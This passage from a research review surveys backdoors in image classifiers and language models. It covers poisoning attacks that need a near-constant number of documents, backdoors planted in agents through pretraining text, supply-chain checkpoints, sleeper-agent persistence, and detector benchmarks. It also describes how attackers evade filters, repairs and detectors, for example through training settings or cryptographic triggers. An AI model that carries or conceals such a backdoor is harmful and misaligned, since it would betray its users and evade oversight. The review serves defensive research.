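*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026), published the same month, tested this method and several others on small language models, much as Min and colleagues had tested image defenses. Fu and Gao's own simple version, which removes one direction per layer, cut the attack success rate from 60.4 to 0 percent in under five seconds. Because one direction dominates in most of these adapters, they could find nearly the right one without the trigger, by adding a polite phrase such as ", thank you" to ordinary prompts and watching how the adapter's output changed. Removing one direction isn't enough when a backdoor is spread evenly over several.

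They then trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass through them, the attack succeeded 92 to 97 percent of the time on adapters cleaned by Li and Kim's method. Most of the other defenses did no better, including fine-pruning and two further 2026 methods:

- Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, realign an adapter's directions with those of the trusted base model, which takes less than 20 seconds.
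- *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights of a model without needing a clean original, but assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

How much this proves depends on what the five examples do to a clean model. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn that some tests of whether a model has forgotten something put new information into it, so an apparent recovery may be new learning. Fu and Gao's second pass has this problem, because it planted the backdoor in a clean model as well as raising the rate to 100 percent for every one of these defenses. After the first pass, the clean model was still at 0 percent, so the return of the backdoor at that point shows that the defenses had left part of it behind. Fu and Gao propose a more thorough method that removes six directions from both matrices and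 kept the rate at 0 percent after the first pass.

Some methods retrain the model against a known backdoor to weaken an unknown one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a backdoor, then trains the model to answer normally when the planted trigger appears. This tends to weaken the unknown backdoor too, because the two group together inside the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies the same effect and suggests that a defender may not have to remove every backdoor separately. It notes that most other removal methods require the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computing power.

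### Persistence or uncertainty

In the image experiments, plain fine-tuning left anything from almost none of a backdoor to nearly all of it, depending on the attack and the dataset. These results supported a prediction that clean retraining would be unreliable for language models, but not that backdoors would generally survive it. The Llama replication supports this prediction. Clean retraining is unreliable because clean examples never penalize the target behavior, which is true for language models as well as image classifiers.

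The work on recovered image backdoors supports a more specific prediction, that an attack success rate near zero doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. The prediction has held for language models in two quite different settings, the pirate-trained Llama models and Fu and Gao's adapters. The evidence is weaker for attackers who plan for retraining, because FAB has no trigger and was tested only on small models.

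Research on image classifiers gave no hint of the effects of model size and written reasoning reported in *Sleeper Agents*. Image classifiers don't write out their reasoning, and the defense papers mostly compared attacks on networks of similar size. These effects suggested that backdoors would persist more as models became more capable. The replication found the opposite effect for distillation and no clear effect of size, so it is still unclear whether backdoors become harder to train away as models grow.

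## Assumptions about data, poison and harm

The image defenses used different methods, but most assumed that an attacker has altered some percentage of a training set, that the defender can inspect that set and retrain, and that the harm is a misclassified image. These assumptions came more from the datasets used to test the defenses than from any theory. CIFAR-10, for example, is small, fully labeled and takes little compute to train on. Each assumption holds for some uses of language models but not for others.

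### How many documents it takes

On a dataset of fixed size, a percentage and a count are interchangeable. One percent of CIFAR-10 is always 500 images, so image researchers could report either without knowing which one makes a backdoor work. The difference matters for language models because developers train larger models on more text. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of that text, the amount of poison grows with the model until planting it becomes impractical. The face-recognition attack of 2017 needed only about 50 images among 600,000, an early hint that attackers might not need a fixed percentage.

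In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

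With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it made no visible difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these percentages:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035 percent

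13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

The same backdoor worked about equally well at two poisoning rates that differ by a factor of 22, so the poisoning rate is a poor measure of the risk.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a Llama model comply with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

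These are simple behaviors, and the pretraining experiments measured them before any safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards, so applying the count to the leading models is an extrapolation.

### What a filter would have to catch

Spectral signatures and similar filters rank the examples and delete a fixed share from the top. Deleting 1 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text would remove 2.6 billion tokens. Even if the filter caught all the poison, it would delete more than 6,000 tokens for every poisoned one. That loss may be acceptable because the training set is so large.

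Getting the poisoned documents into that 1 percent is harder. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and 1.5 million would fall in that 1 percent. As the dataset grows, the number of odd but harmless documents grows too, while the number of poisoned ones stays the same.

The condition for spectral signatures' mathematical guarantee also becomes much harder to meet, because the clean and poisoned averages have to be farther apart when the poisoned share is smaller. If the whole dataset counts as a single class, they must be about 410 standard deviations apart for the small model and 1,900 for the large one, compared with 24.5 when 1 percent is poisoned. A filter might still work without meeting this condition, but the proof would no longer be a reason to expect it to.

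The newer text filters, CUBE and *GradSentry*, were tested on data in which a tenth of the examples were poisoned. *GradSentry* looks for a valley between two peaks in its scores, and 250 poisoned documents among 155 million would not make a visible peak. However, these tests used fine-tuning data, which is much smaller and where an attacker's share can be much larger.

An imperfect filter can stop the smallest attack that worked. Removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few. But the attacker can plant more. If they plant 25,000, which is only 0.016 percent of the larger model's text, a filter that catches 99 percent still leaves 250. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* therefore concludes that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost every poisoned document.

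The attacker has to get the documents into the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Wikipedia to the public discussion features of ordinary web pages. Developers collect such pages automatically and then discard much of what they find, so Graf and colleagues built a method for estimating how much malicious content would remain. They conclude that attackers may be able to poison training data by posting text on other people's pages. A backdoor depends on the number of documents that survive this selection, which may be far below the number the attacker posts.

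### Who has the data

The activation filters for images assume that a defender can train a network, delete what looks like poison and retrain from scratch. With 50,000 small images, this is easy to repeat whenever a setting changes. Activation clustering even involved training an extra network to decide whether a suspicious group was poison.

For a large language model, each repetition means another pretraining run. Even researchers who study poisoning have trouble affording this. Souly and colleagues resumed training from public checkpoints in their smaller experiments because full runs were too expensive. *Agentic Backdoors* did not repeat its tests at lower poisoning rates for lack of computing power. A defender who wanted to compare several filters by retraining after each would have to pay for a pretraining run per filter.

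The assumption is much more realistic for fine-tuning. A fine-tuning set of 1,000 to 100,000 examples is comparable in size to an image dataset, and a developer who has the set can filter it and fine-tune again. However, this only removes poison that came from the fine-tuning data. If the backdoor was already in the pretrained model, fine-tuning from that model again brings it back.

A defender can also hold the data without knowing where it came from. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a less obvious route. Developers can train an agent on records of an agent at work, and an attacker who tampers with the environment where it works can corrupt those records without access to the training pipeline. The defender would then have produced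 every example in-house and would have no untrusted supplier to suspect.

Someone who downloads a finished model has no dataset to filter, but may have an earlier version of the same model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises users to check each new version of a model against the original it was built from. Ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights throughout the model, whereas an edit like Lazarus concentrates large changes in a few neurons, so the comparison can help reveal the edit. It is less useful against poisoned data, because a backdoor learned through ordinary training may change the weights much as harmless fine-tuning does. It also can't reveal a backdoor already in the original model.

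### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Most organizations that build on language models depend on datasets and models made by others. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), Microsoft's account of supply-chain attacks on coding agents, describes both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to make an agent run an attacker's code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that attackers could tamper with software packages and prompt templates, and warns that agent models shared on sites such as Hugging Face can contain backdoors.

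Backdooring a downloadable model takes only modest resources. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting the same backdoor in five major models, using one small fine-tuning run for each. The trigger was a concept with no fixed wording, so a search for a suspicious string would have found nothing. A French news article, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes a researcher who backdoored an open model for less than 100 dollars.

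All of these are demonstrations, and there appears to be no documented case of an attacker using a backdoor in a language model's weights against real users. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, and Pogorelec report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but this covers only one technique, which Microsoft had announced a day or two earlier.

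Attackers did hit the agent supply chain that month, but with conventional malware. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent software appeared on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. They stole login credentials for cloud and developer services when Python started. Security tools can look for malicious code of this kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such code from a backdoored model, which has learned a conditional rule and contains no malicious code.

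The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Victims of sabotage are generally reluctant to publicize it and attackers have no reason to, as Banerjee argues in an essay for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS. A backdoor that nobody has triggered would also leave nothing to report. But attackers may not have bothered with backdoors, since they can already get the credentials with a malicious software package.

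### Harm without a wrong label

A backdoored classifier can only give an answer from its list of classes. The defender knows the list and the correct label for each labeled test image, so harm means that the classifier's label differs from the correct one. Image defenses regularly relied on this knowledge. *Neural Cleanse* ran one trigger search per class, and several repair methods trained the network to give the correct label even when an image contained a reconstructed trigger.

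Language models have too many possible outputs to list, and a harmful output can also look like a good one. Insecure code, for example, may do exactly what the user asked for and pass ordinary functional tests. Security scanners may miss it too. Schneier's *Subverting LLM Coders* describes an attack called CODEBREAKER, which uses a language model to disguise vulnerabilities without changing what the code does. The disguise lets both the poisoned training examples and the code that the backdoored model later writes get past strong vulnerability detectors.

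When a backdoor disables refusals, the harm is that the model answers requests it should refuse, though its answers may be accurate and fluent. Defenders can at least prepare for this case by collecting such requests. DeCNIP relied on requests of this kind to find the neurons it shrank.

Other harms are harder to test for. Banerjee lists systematic ideological bias and secret loyalties alongside basic backdoors as ways to subvert a model. A model that leans toward one government's positions might never give a plainly false answer. The lean would show only as a pattern across many answers, and people would disagree about where bias begins.

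Image defenders could check every class and know that they had covered every possible target. Language model defenders have no such list, so they need an idea of what harm to look for. A defender who tests for disabled refusals can miss a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities, and clean results on tests for both don't show whether the model has secret loyalties.

### Poisoning an agent before it becomes one

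When a language model works as an agent, the harm is an action it takes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoned web text could lead to a harmful action even if the developer used only clean data after pretraining. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then trained each model to work as a command-line agent, using only clean examples.

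The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs. The ordinary trigger is a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request. The rare trigger is an unusual string that the attacker must put where the agent will read it.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
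| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training did not prevent the attack. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 91.3 and 92.7 percent after the next two stages. Models pretrained without poison never produced the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and they scored within a point of the clean models on general tests.

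An attacker normally has to get the trigger into the deployed model's input, but the victim unknowingly supplies this ordinary one. The backdoor worked just as well on versions of the trigger that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so a defender who found some of the poison would still lack a complete list of inputs to block.

The 92.7 percent figure depends on allowing 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would produce it. The researchers defend this measure on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a machine, but it makes the figure hard to compare with attack success rates on images, which normally allow one attempt per picture.

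The attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents, since a rate of 0.1 percent meant about 500,000. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the rare trigger, and with 2,500 documents the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably taught Souly and colleagues' models to write gibberish. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore be nearly constant for each behavior, but much higher for behaviors that are harder to learn or have to survive more training. Souly and colleagues left that question open, and the agent experiments don't settle it because all three models read the same amount of text.

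For the same reason, the rise from 13.1 to 92.7 percent reflects model size, not the amount of data. The researchers expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, though three small models are limited evidence for that. Their backdoor always produced the same command. It is still unknown whether poisoned web text can plant something more flexible, such as a vulnerability tailored to each program the agent edits.

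### Checking actions instead of models

Agents also give defenders a chance to spot an attack from the output alone, which image classifiers did not. A traffic-sign classifier routinely outputs "speed limit", so that answer isn't suspicious even when a backdoor causes it. But an agent's command to download and run a program from an unknown source is suspicious regardless of what prompted it.

Because nobody can guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors* treats checking actions before they run as the more practical defense. Microsoft's guidance, as Pogorelec summarizes it, similarly recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and asking a person to approve high-impact actions. None of these defenses requires the defender to have the training data, know the trigger, or even know whether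 the model has a backdoor.

These measures work best when the harmful action falls outside the agent's job. If a coding agent adds a subtle vulnerability to a file it is allowed to edit, permissions don't block the change, and a person asked to approve it would have to spot the flaw.

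## How the defenses were tested

Researchers who propose a backdoor defense usually choose the attacks, datasets and settings used to test it, so a low attack success rate in their paper can come from a strong defense or an easy test. The SPECTRE filter, for instance, removed nearly all the poisoned samples in ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 but almost none in attacks that Qi and colleagues designed a year later to evade this kind of defense.

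### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defense papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and recorded how the inventors had tested each defense. About 58 percent of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67 percent at security conferences and 55 percent at AI conferences.

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them, but their own count contradicts this. The count is more reliable because they examined the papers one by one. However, it records only whether a paper considered such an attacker, and they warn that this alone doesn't show that a defense works.

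Most of the papers used easy datasets. Over 73 percent used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and about 20 percent used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common test attacks were the *BadNets* patch and the blended pattern, both from 2017. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021.

Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were. An attack that is hard to notice in the image can still be visible in the model's activations. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet's warping this way, and Adaptive-Blend as the reverse. Testing a defense against more attacks therefore adds little if they are all hidden in the same way.

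### The same defenses on harder images

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They tested 15 defenses against five attacks on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

Metasift, which cleans the data before training, was the only defense that worked on ImageNet. It kept the attack success rate at 1 percent or below and clean accuracy between about 66 and 80 percent. The other defenses either left the backdoor working or ruined the classifier, and many runs hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours. NAD and I-BAU severely damaged accuracy on ImageNet, although NAD had been among the best defenses on the two easier datasets.

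Metasift's classifiers averaged about 12 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, even when the training data contained no poison, compared with 68 percent for NAD. None of the 15 defenses did well on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Part of the collapse may come from the settings, because Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default values in its published code. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defenses. Results also varied by chance. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy hardly changed for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. A paper that reports a single run could easily have reported an unusually good one.

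### Several attacks at once

Data collected from the web can contain poison from several independent attackers. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven backdoors in one CIFAR-10 classifier and six in a classifier of German traffic signs. Each backdoor had its own trigger and target class, and no image carried two triggers. The classifiers learned all the backdoors and lost little accuracy on clean images.

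Against simultaneous attacks, six existing defenses, including *Neural Cleanse*, activation clustering and spectral signatures, left average attack success rates of 64.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 84.3 percent on traffic signs. The same defenses were already unreliable against one attack at a time, with reported success rates averaging about 48 and 49 percent.

Alex and colleagues suggest that with *Neural Cleanse*, so many target classes had small masks that none stood out. This explanation fits CIFAR-10, where seven of ten classes were targets, better than the traffic signs, where only six of 43 were. The method had handled up to eight target classes in its original tests.

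The attacks also affected each other. A single-pixel trigger worked 1 percent of the time on traffic signs when it was the only attack, but more than 90 percent of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack, which put a patch in the same corner, made the network sensitive to that corner. A defender who tests one attack at a time could dismiss the single pixel as harmless.

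Their own defense, BaDLoss, watches how quickly the network learns each training example. It records the example's loss after each of 30 passes through the data and compares this curve with those of 250 examples known to be clean:

score(i) = log of the average of ‖sᵢ − g‖ over the 50 nearest clean curves g

where sᵢ is the list of losses for example i. Poisoned examples can be unusually easy or unusually hard to learn, and either gives a high score. The defender discards the 40 percent of examples with the highest scores and retrains. With several attacks present, average attack success fell to 8.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10.3 percent on traffic signs.

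Discarding 40 percent of the data is a lot when only 8 to 10 percent is poisoned. In the tests with one attack, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 92 to 85 percent. In the same tests, the attack success rate on traffic signs was still 32.7 percent with BaDLoss, compared with 9.7 percent with *Neural Cleanse*. Alex and colleagues expect that an informed attacker could choose triggers and poisoning rates that make the loss curves look normal.

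### Attacks had easy tests too

Lenient testing can also make attacks look stronger than they are. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that researchers usually study detection and repair separately. A real attacker wants a backdoor to escape detection and survive repair, but these goals conflict. Poisoning more images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

They measured this conflict on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger. With five poisoned images, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, and their detector could barely tell the backdoored networks from clean ones (ROC-AUC 0.56). With 20 images, the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time, and the detector's ROC-AUC rose to 0.80. Removing a backdoor planted with 10 images reduced accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point, while removing one planted with 2,000 images reduced it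 by nearly two.

Their repair method starts from a copy of the suspect network and trains it on a few trusted images to minimize

classification loss + λ_S · S + λ_P · ‖θ − θ₀‖

Here θ₀ is the suspect network's weights and θ is the copy's. S is large when the copy arranges the classes internally as the original did, so training pushes the copy toward a different arrangement. The last term protects accuracy by keeping the copy's weights close to the original's. Training should move clean images to the new arrangement but leave images with the trigger where they were.

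Lukas and Kerschbaum also found a fair way to choose a defense's settings. The defender plants a *BadNets* backdoor in their own model and keeps the settings that remove it best. This requires no knowledge of the real attack, whereas NAD's original tests used a different setting for each attack. Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned every defense in the comparison this way, and stopped each repair before accuracy fell by more than two points.

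The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a defender with 500 trusted images, 1 percent of the training set.

| Attack | No defense | New repair method | Fine-tuning with weight decay | *Neural Cleanse* repair | Detector's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 100% | 3% | 13% | 13% | 0.76 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 94% | 0% | 45% | 72% | 0.65 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 100% | 0% | 12% | 53% | 0.73 |
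| Clean-label | 98% | 1% | 64% | 95% | 0.68 |
| Reflections | 38% | 3% | 6% | 26% | 0.70 |
| WaNet | 29% | 4% | 14% | 28% | 0.65 |

The new method stopped all six attacks, including the two that Qi and colleagues had designed to evade activation filters. On ImageNet it needed 2.5 percent of the training data, or about 31,000 trusted images. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, did better than most of the specialized defenses. After repair with *Neural Cleanse*, Adaptive-Patch still succeeded 53 percent of the time. Qi and colleagues had reported 2.2 percent after the same kind of repair, so the outcome depends heavily on the setup.

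The detector was only moderately good at finding these backdoors. The attacks failed mainly because the defender could easily repair any suspicious model without being sure it had a backdoor.

Lukas and Kerschbaum then designed two attacks against their own method, and both got past the repair even when the defender had 5 percent of the training data. The first needs only poisoned data. It puts one of eight small triggers on each training image and uses several of them together at test time. After the repair, this attack still succeeded on at least 35 percent of triggered inputs, but the detector easily found the backdoored models. The second attack requires control of the training run and concentrates the backdoor in a small, random share of the weights. Its success rate stayed at or above 75 percent after the repair, and the detector's ROC-AUC was at most 0.66. Only an attacker who controlled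 training got a backdoor past both the repair and the detector.

There are two reasons to be less optimistic. On CLIP, a model that connects images and text, the detector found the backdoors reliably, but 1 percent of clean data was too little to remove most of them within the two-point limit. Lukas and Kerschbaum also judged repairs by the attack success rate, and Min and colleagues later showed that this rate can be near zero in a network that relearns its backdoor from five poisoned images.

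### Building models to test detectors on

To test a detector for finished models, researchers need many models, some backdoored and some clean. The largest effort to build such a collection was TrojAI, a program that began in 2020 and was run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its researchers called backdoors "trojans". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored.

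Teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran the software on hidden models, without an internet connection and with nobody from the team watching. This kept people from inspecting the models or solving cases by hand. Teams could still tune a detector by resubmitting it about every 12 hours and watching its score, so the organizers held back another set of models to measure this overfitting. Over time the organizers released fewer example models, in some rounds just one clean and one backdoored, to favor detectors that didn't depend on many examples.

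The image rounds grew harder by adding many of the variations that attackers had explored. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one color, and others changed the color of the whole picture. Text triggers were simpler, always words or short phrases. Reese and colleagues note that the program tried no text equivalent of a whole-image filter, such as a change of style.

The three rounds devoted to large language models came late and contained only 194 models, about 1 percent of the total, with up to 9 billion parameters. In the first of these rounds, the backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. The models had learned the phrases so well that one of them, given the word "mercury", always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The organizers then switched to a less rigid target behavior, in which the model answers the question correctly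 and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product.

The training method also affected how hard the test was. When organizers train each model from scratch, the weights differ greatly between models, which hides the backdoor's effect. Training large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the organizers fine-tuned all of them from existing models. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier for methods that compare weights with a clean original.

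They describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt. They also call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. That claim is too broad for backdoors with a fixed response, which BAIT found in most of the open models it scanned, but it fits the variable triggers that the program did not test.

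TrojAI also scored attempts to remove backdoors from language models:

Fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × MMLU_after / MMLU_before

ASR is the attack success rate, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. A score of 1 means the defense removed the backdoor without reducing the model's general knowledge. The best of seven entries on a December 2024 leaderboard scored 0.52.

### Classifiers that judge other models

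With thousands of models labeled as backdoored or clean, a defender can train a meta classifier to tell the two apart. An early version, MNTD, runs each model on a set of chosen inputs and classifies the model from its outputs. Other meta classifiers use only the model's weights.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2022, tested meta classifiers against backdoors designed to be hard to find. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 8,000 image classifiers for it, as described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). They started the backdoored classifiers from clean networks, penalized differences from clean networks during training, and trained the classifiers to ignore triggers that were only nearly right. The competition included no language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors in them.

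Some entrants trained backdoored networks to fool three existing detectors. MNTD did no better than chance on the winning entries, even though the organizers had trained it on those networks. The organizers then used one of the three best methods to make 1,000 new networks and challenged the other entrants to detect the backdoors. *Neural Cleanse* had a ROC-AUC of 0.60 on these networks and MNTD had 0.50, but two teams scored a perfect 1.00.

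The best new detectors were surprisingly simple. One team summarized each layer's weights with basic statistics and trained a small model on those. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector can catch a backdoor that evades every known one. But the competition favored defenders, who had labeled networks to learn from and built their detectors after the attackers had finished, so no attacker trained a network to evade the winning detectors.

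### Working triggers and real ones

The 2023 challenge moved to language models, and the task changed to finding the triggers for known harmful texts. Each entrant received a Pythia model, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters in the smaller category, and a list of harmful texts that its backdoors produced. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) says each model had thousands of backdoors, while one winning team's account, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, says hundreds.

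The organizers scored each proposed trigger on how often it produced the harmful text and how closely it matched the real trigger. The second score, called recall, counts overlapping sequences of words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for several search methods.

| Method | Recall | Proposed triggers that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling known triggers | 0.14 | not given |
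| PEZ | 0.105 | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 5.6% |
| UAT | 0.131 | 3.0% |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 98.7% |

GCG, a search guided by gradients, found a working input almost every time, but its inputs were barely more similar to the real triggers than random sentences were. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper by one of the teams, reports that the best entries in the competition had a recall of about 0.16. Finding a working input is weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had argued about images.

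The competition was easier than real defense in other ways. Every model had backdoors, so false alarms didn't matter, and the entrants knew each target behavior in advance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* suggests that the organizers may also have deliberately made the backdoors easier to recover. A similar competition for models that write code, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), also supplied the targets and used the same two scores.

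### Changing only the training settings

The organizers of these collections had to decide how to train the backdoored models. In one TrojAI set of 420 language models, they drew poisoning rates between 1 and 10 percent and learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) argues that such values suit someone who wants an effective backdoor quickly. An attacker who wants to avoid detection might choose different ones.

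They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, which they trained to classify either film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or a sentence structure. They kept the attack itself the same and changed only how hard they trained the model on the poisoned data:

- Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3 percent and a learning rate of 0.00001, and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70 percent.
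- Conservative training stopped at the same point but used a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent and half the learning rate.
- Aggressive training kept the 3 percent poisoning rate, multiplied the learning rate by five and continued for 200 passes through the data.

The detectors were PICCOLO, DBS and a meta classifier based on the weight-statistics method that won the 2022 challenge. On a standard set of 140 TrojAI models, they caught 81, 69 and 69 percent of the backdoored ones. In the new experiments, both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. The meta classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100 percent to 0.

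PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger t that minimizes

L(t) = average over clean inputs x of −log p(target class | x with t added)

Yan and colleagues plotted this loss around the real trigger in models whose trigger was a sentence. It was about 0.6 after moderate training but about 5.0 after conservative training, because conservative training stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough. The search could still reach the real trigger, but a loss that high wouldn't look suspicious. The 5.0 figure is puzzling, since at least 70 percent of attacks should have succeeded and every successful attack on a two-class model has a loss below 0.7, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

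Aggressive training caused a different problem, because the model then responded only to the exact trigger and not to similar inputs. The loss was nearly flat over a large area around the trigger, so the gradient couldn't guide the search. WaNet needed extra training images with random warps to make its trigger this exact, but here a higher learning rate and longer training were enough.

The meta classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model than in any of the 100 models it had learned from. Those models used typical TrojAI settings, and the aggressively trained ones did not resemble either the clean or the backdoored ones among them. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta classifiers on models with more varied settings, which would probably help until an attacker chose settings outside the new range.

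The study tested one small model on two-class tasks, and some of the detectors were already weak. PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in film reviews, so its detection rate could not fall much further. The result is still worrying because the attacker needed neither a new kind of trigger nor a special training objective. The sleeper agent replication on Llama models found that backdoor removal was similarly sensitive, since changing only the optimizer could determine whether safety training worked.

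### Adaptive tests of language-model defenses

Abad and colleagues' count ends partway through 2025 and combines images with text, so it can't show whether researchers test language model defenses more strictly than image defenses. Individual papers from 2025 and 2026 vary in strictness. The BAIT and CSO-LLM papers looked for attacks that would beat their own methods. The GradSentry and DeCNIP papers used only attacks older than their defenses. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector for edited neurons only on their own family of edits.

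Two out of five is below the review's 58 percent, but five papers are too few to establish a rate, and they give no reason to think the habit has improved. Inventors had also published attacks that beat their own methods before, as Liu and colleagues did with pruning in 2018.

ICLScan did far worse on Bullwinkel and colleagues' sleeper agents than in its own paper, while BAIT held up better. Testing on models that the defenses' inventors hadn't built was enough to show this difference, without an adaptive attack. Varying the training settings, as Yan and colleagues did, would also take little extra work for anyone who already trains backdoored models to evaluate a defense.

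## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

An experiment can show that an attack beats one particular defense. It can't show whether a better defense would have stopped the attack, but a proof sometimes can. Cryptographers have proved that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a reasonable time. Other proofs favor the defender. The outcome depends mostly on how the attacker plants the backdoor and what the defender can see.

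### Signatures as triggers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The trigger is a small change that the key holder calculates for each input, rather than a fixed patch or phrase.

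To define "undetectable", they compare this model with one from an honest training procedure. A detector D receives one of the two and has to tell which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if every D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

| Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A negligible amount shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. D can only send inputs and read outputs in the black-box version, but also gets a complete description of the model, including its weights, in the white-box version.

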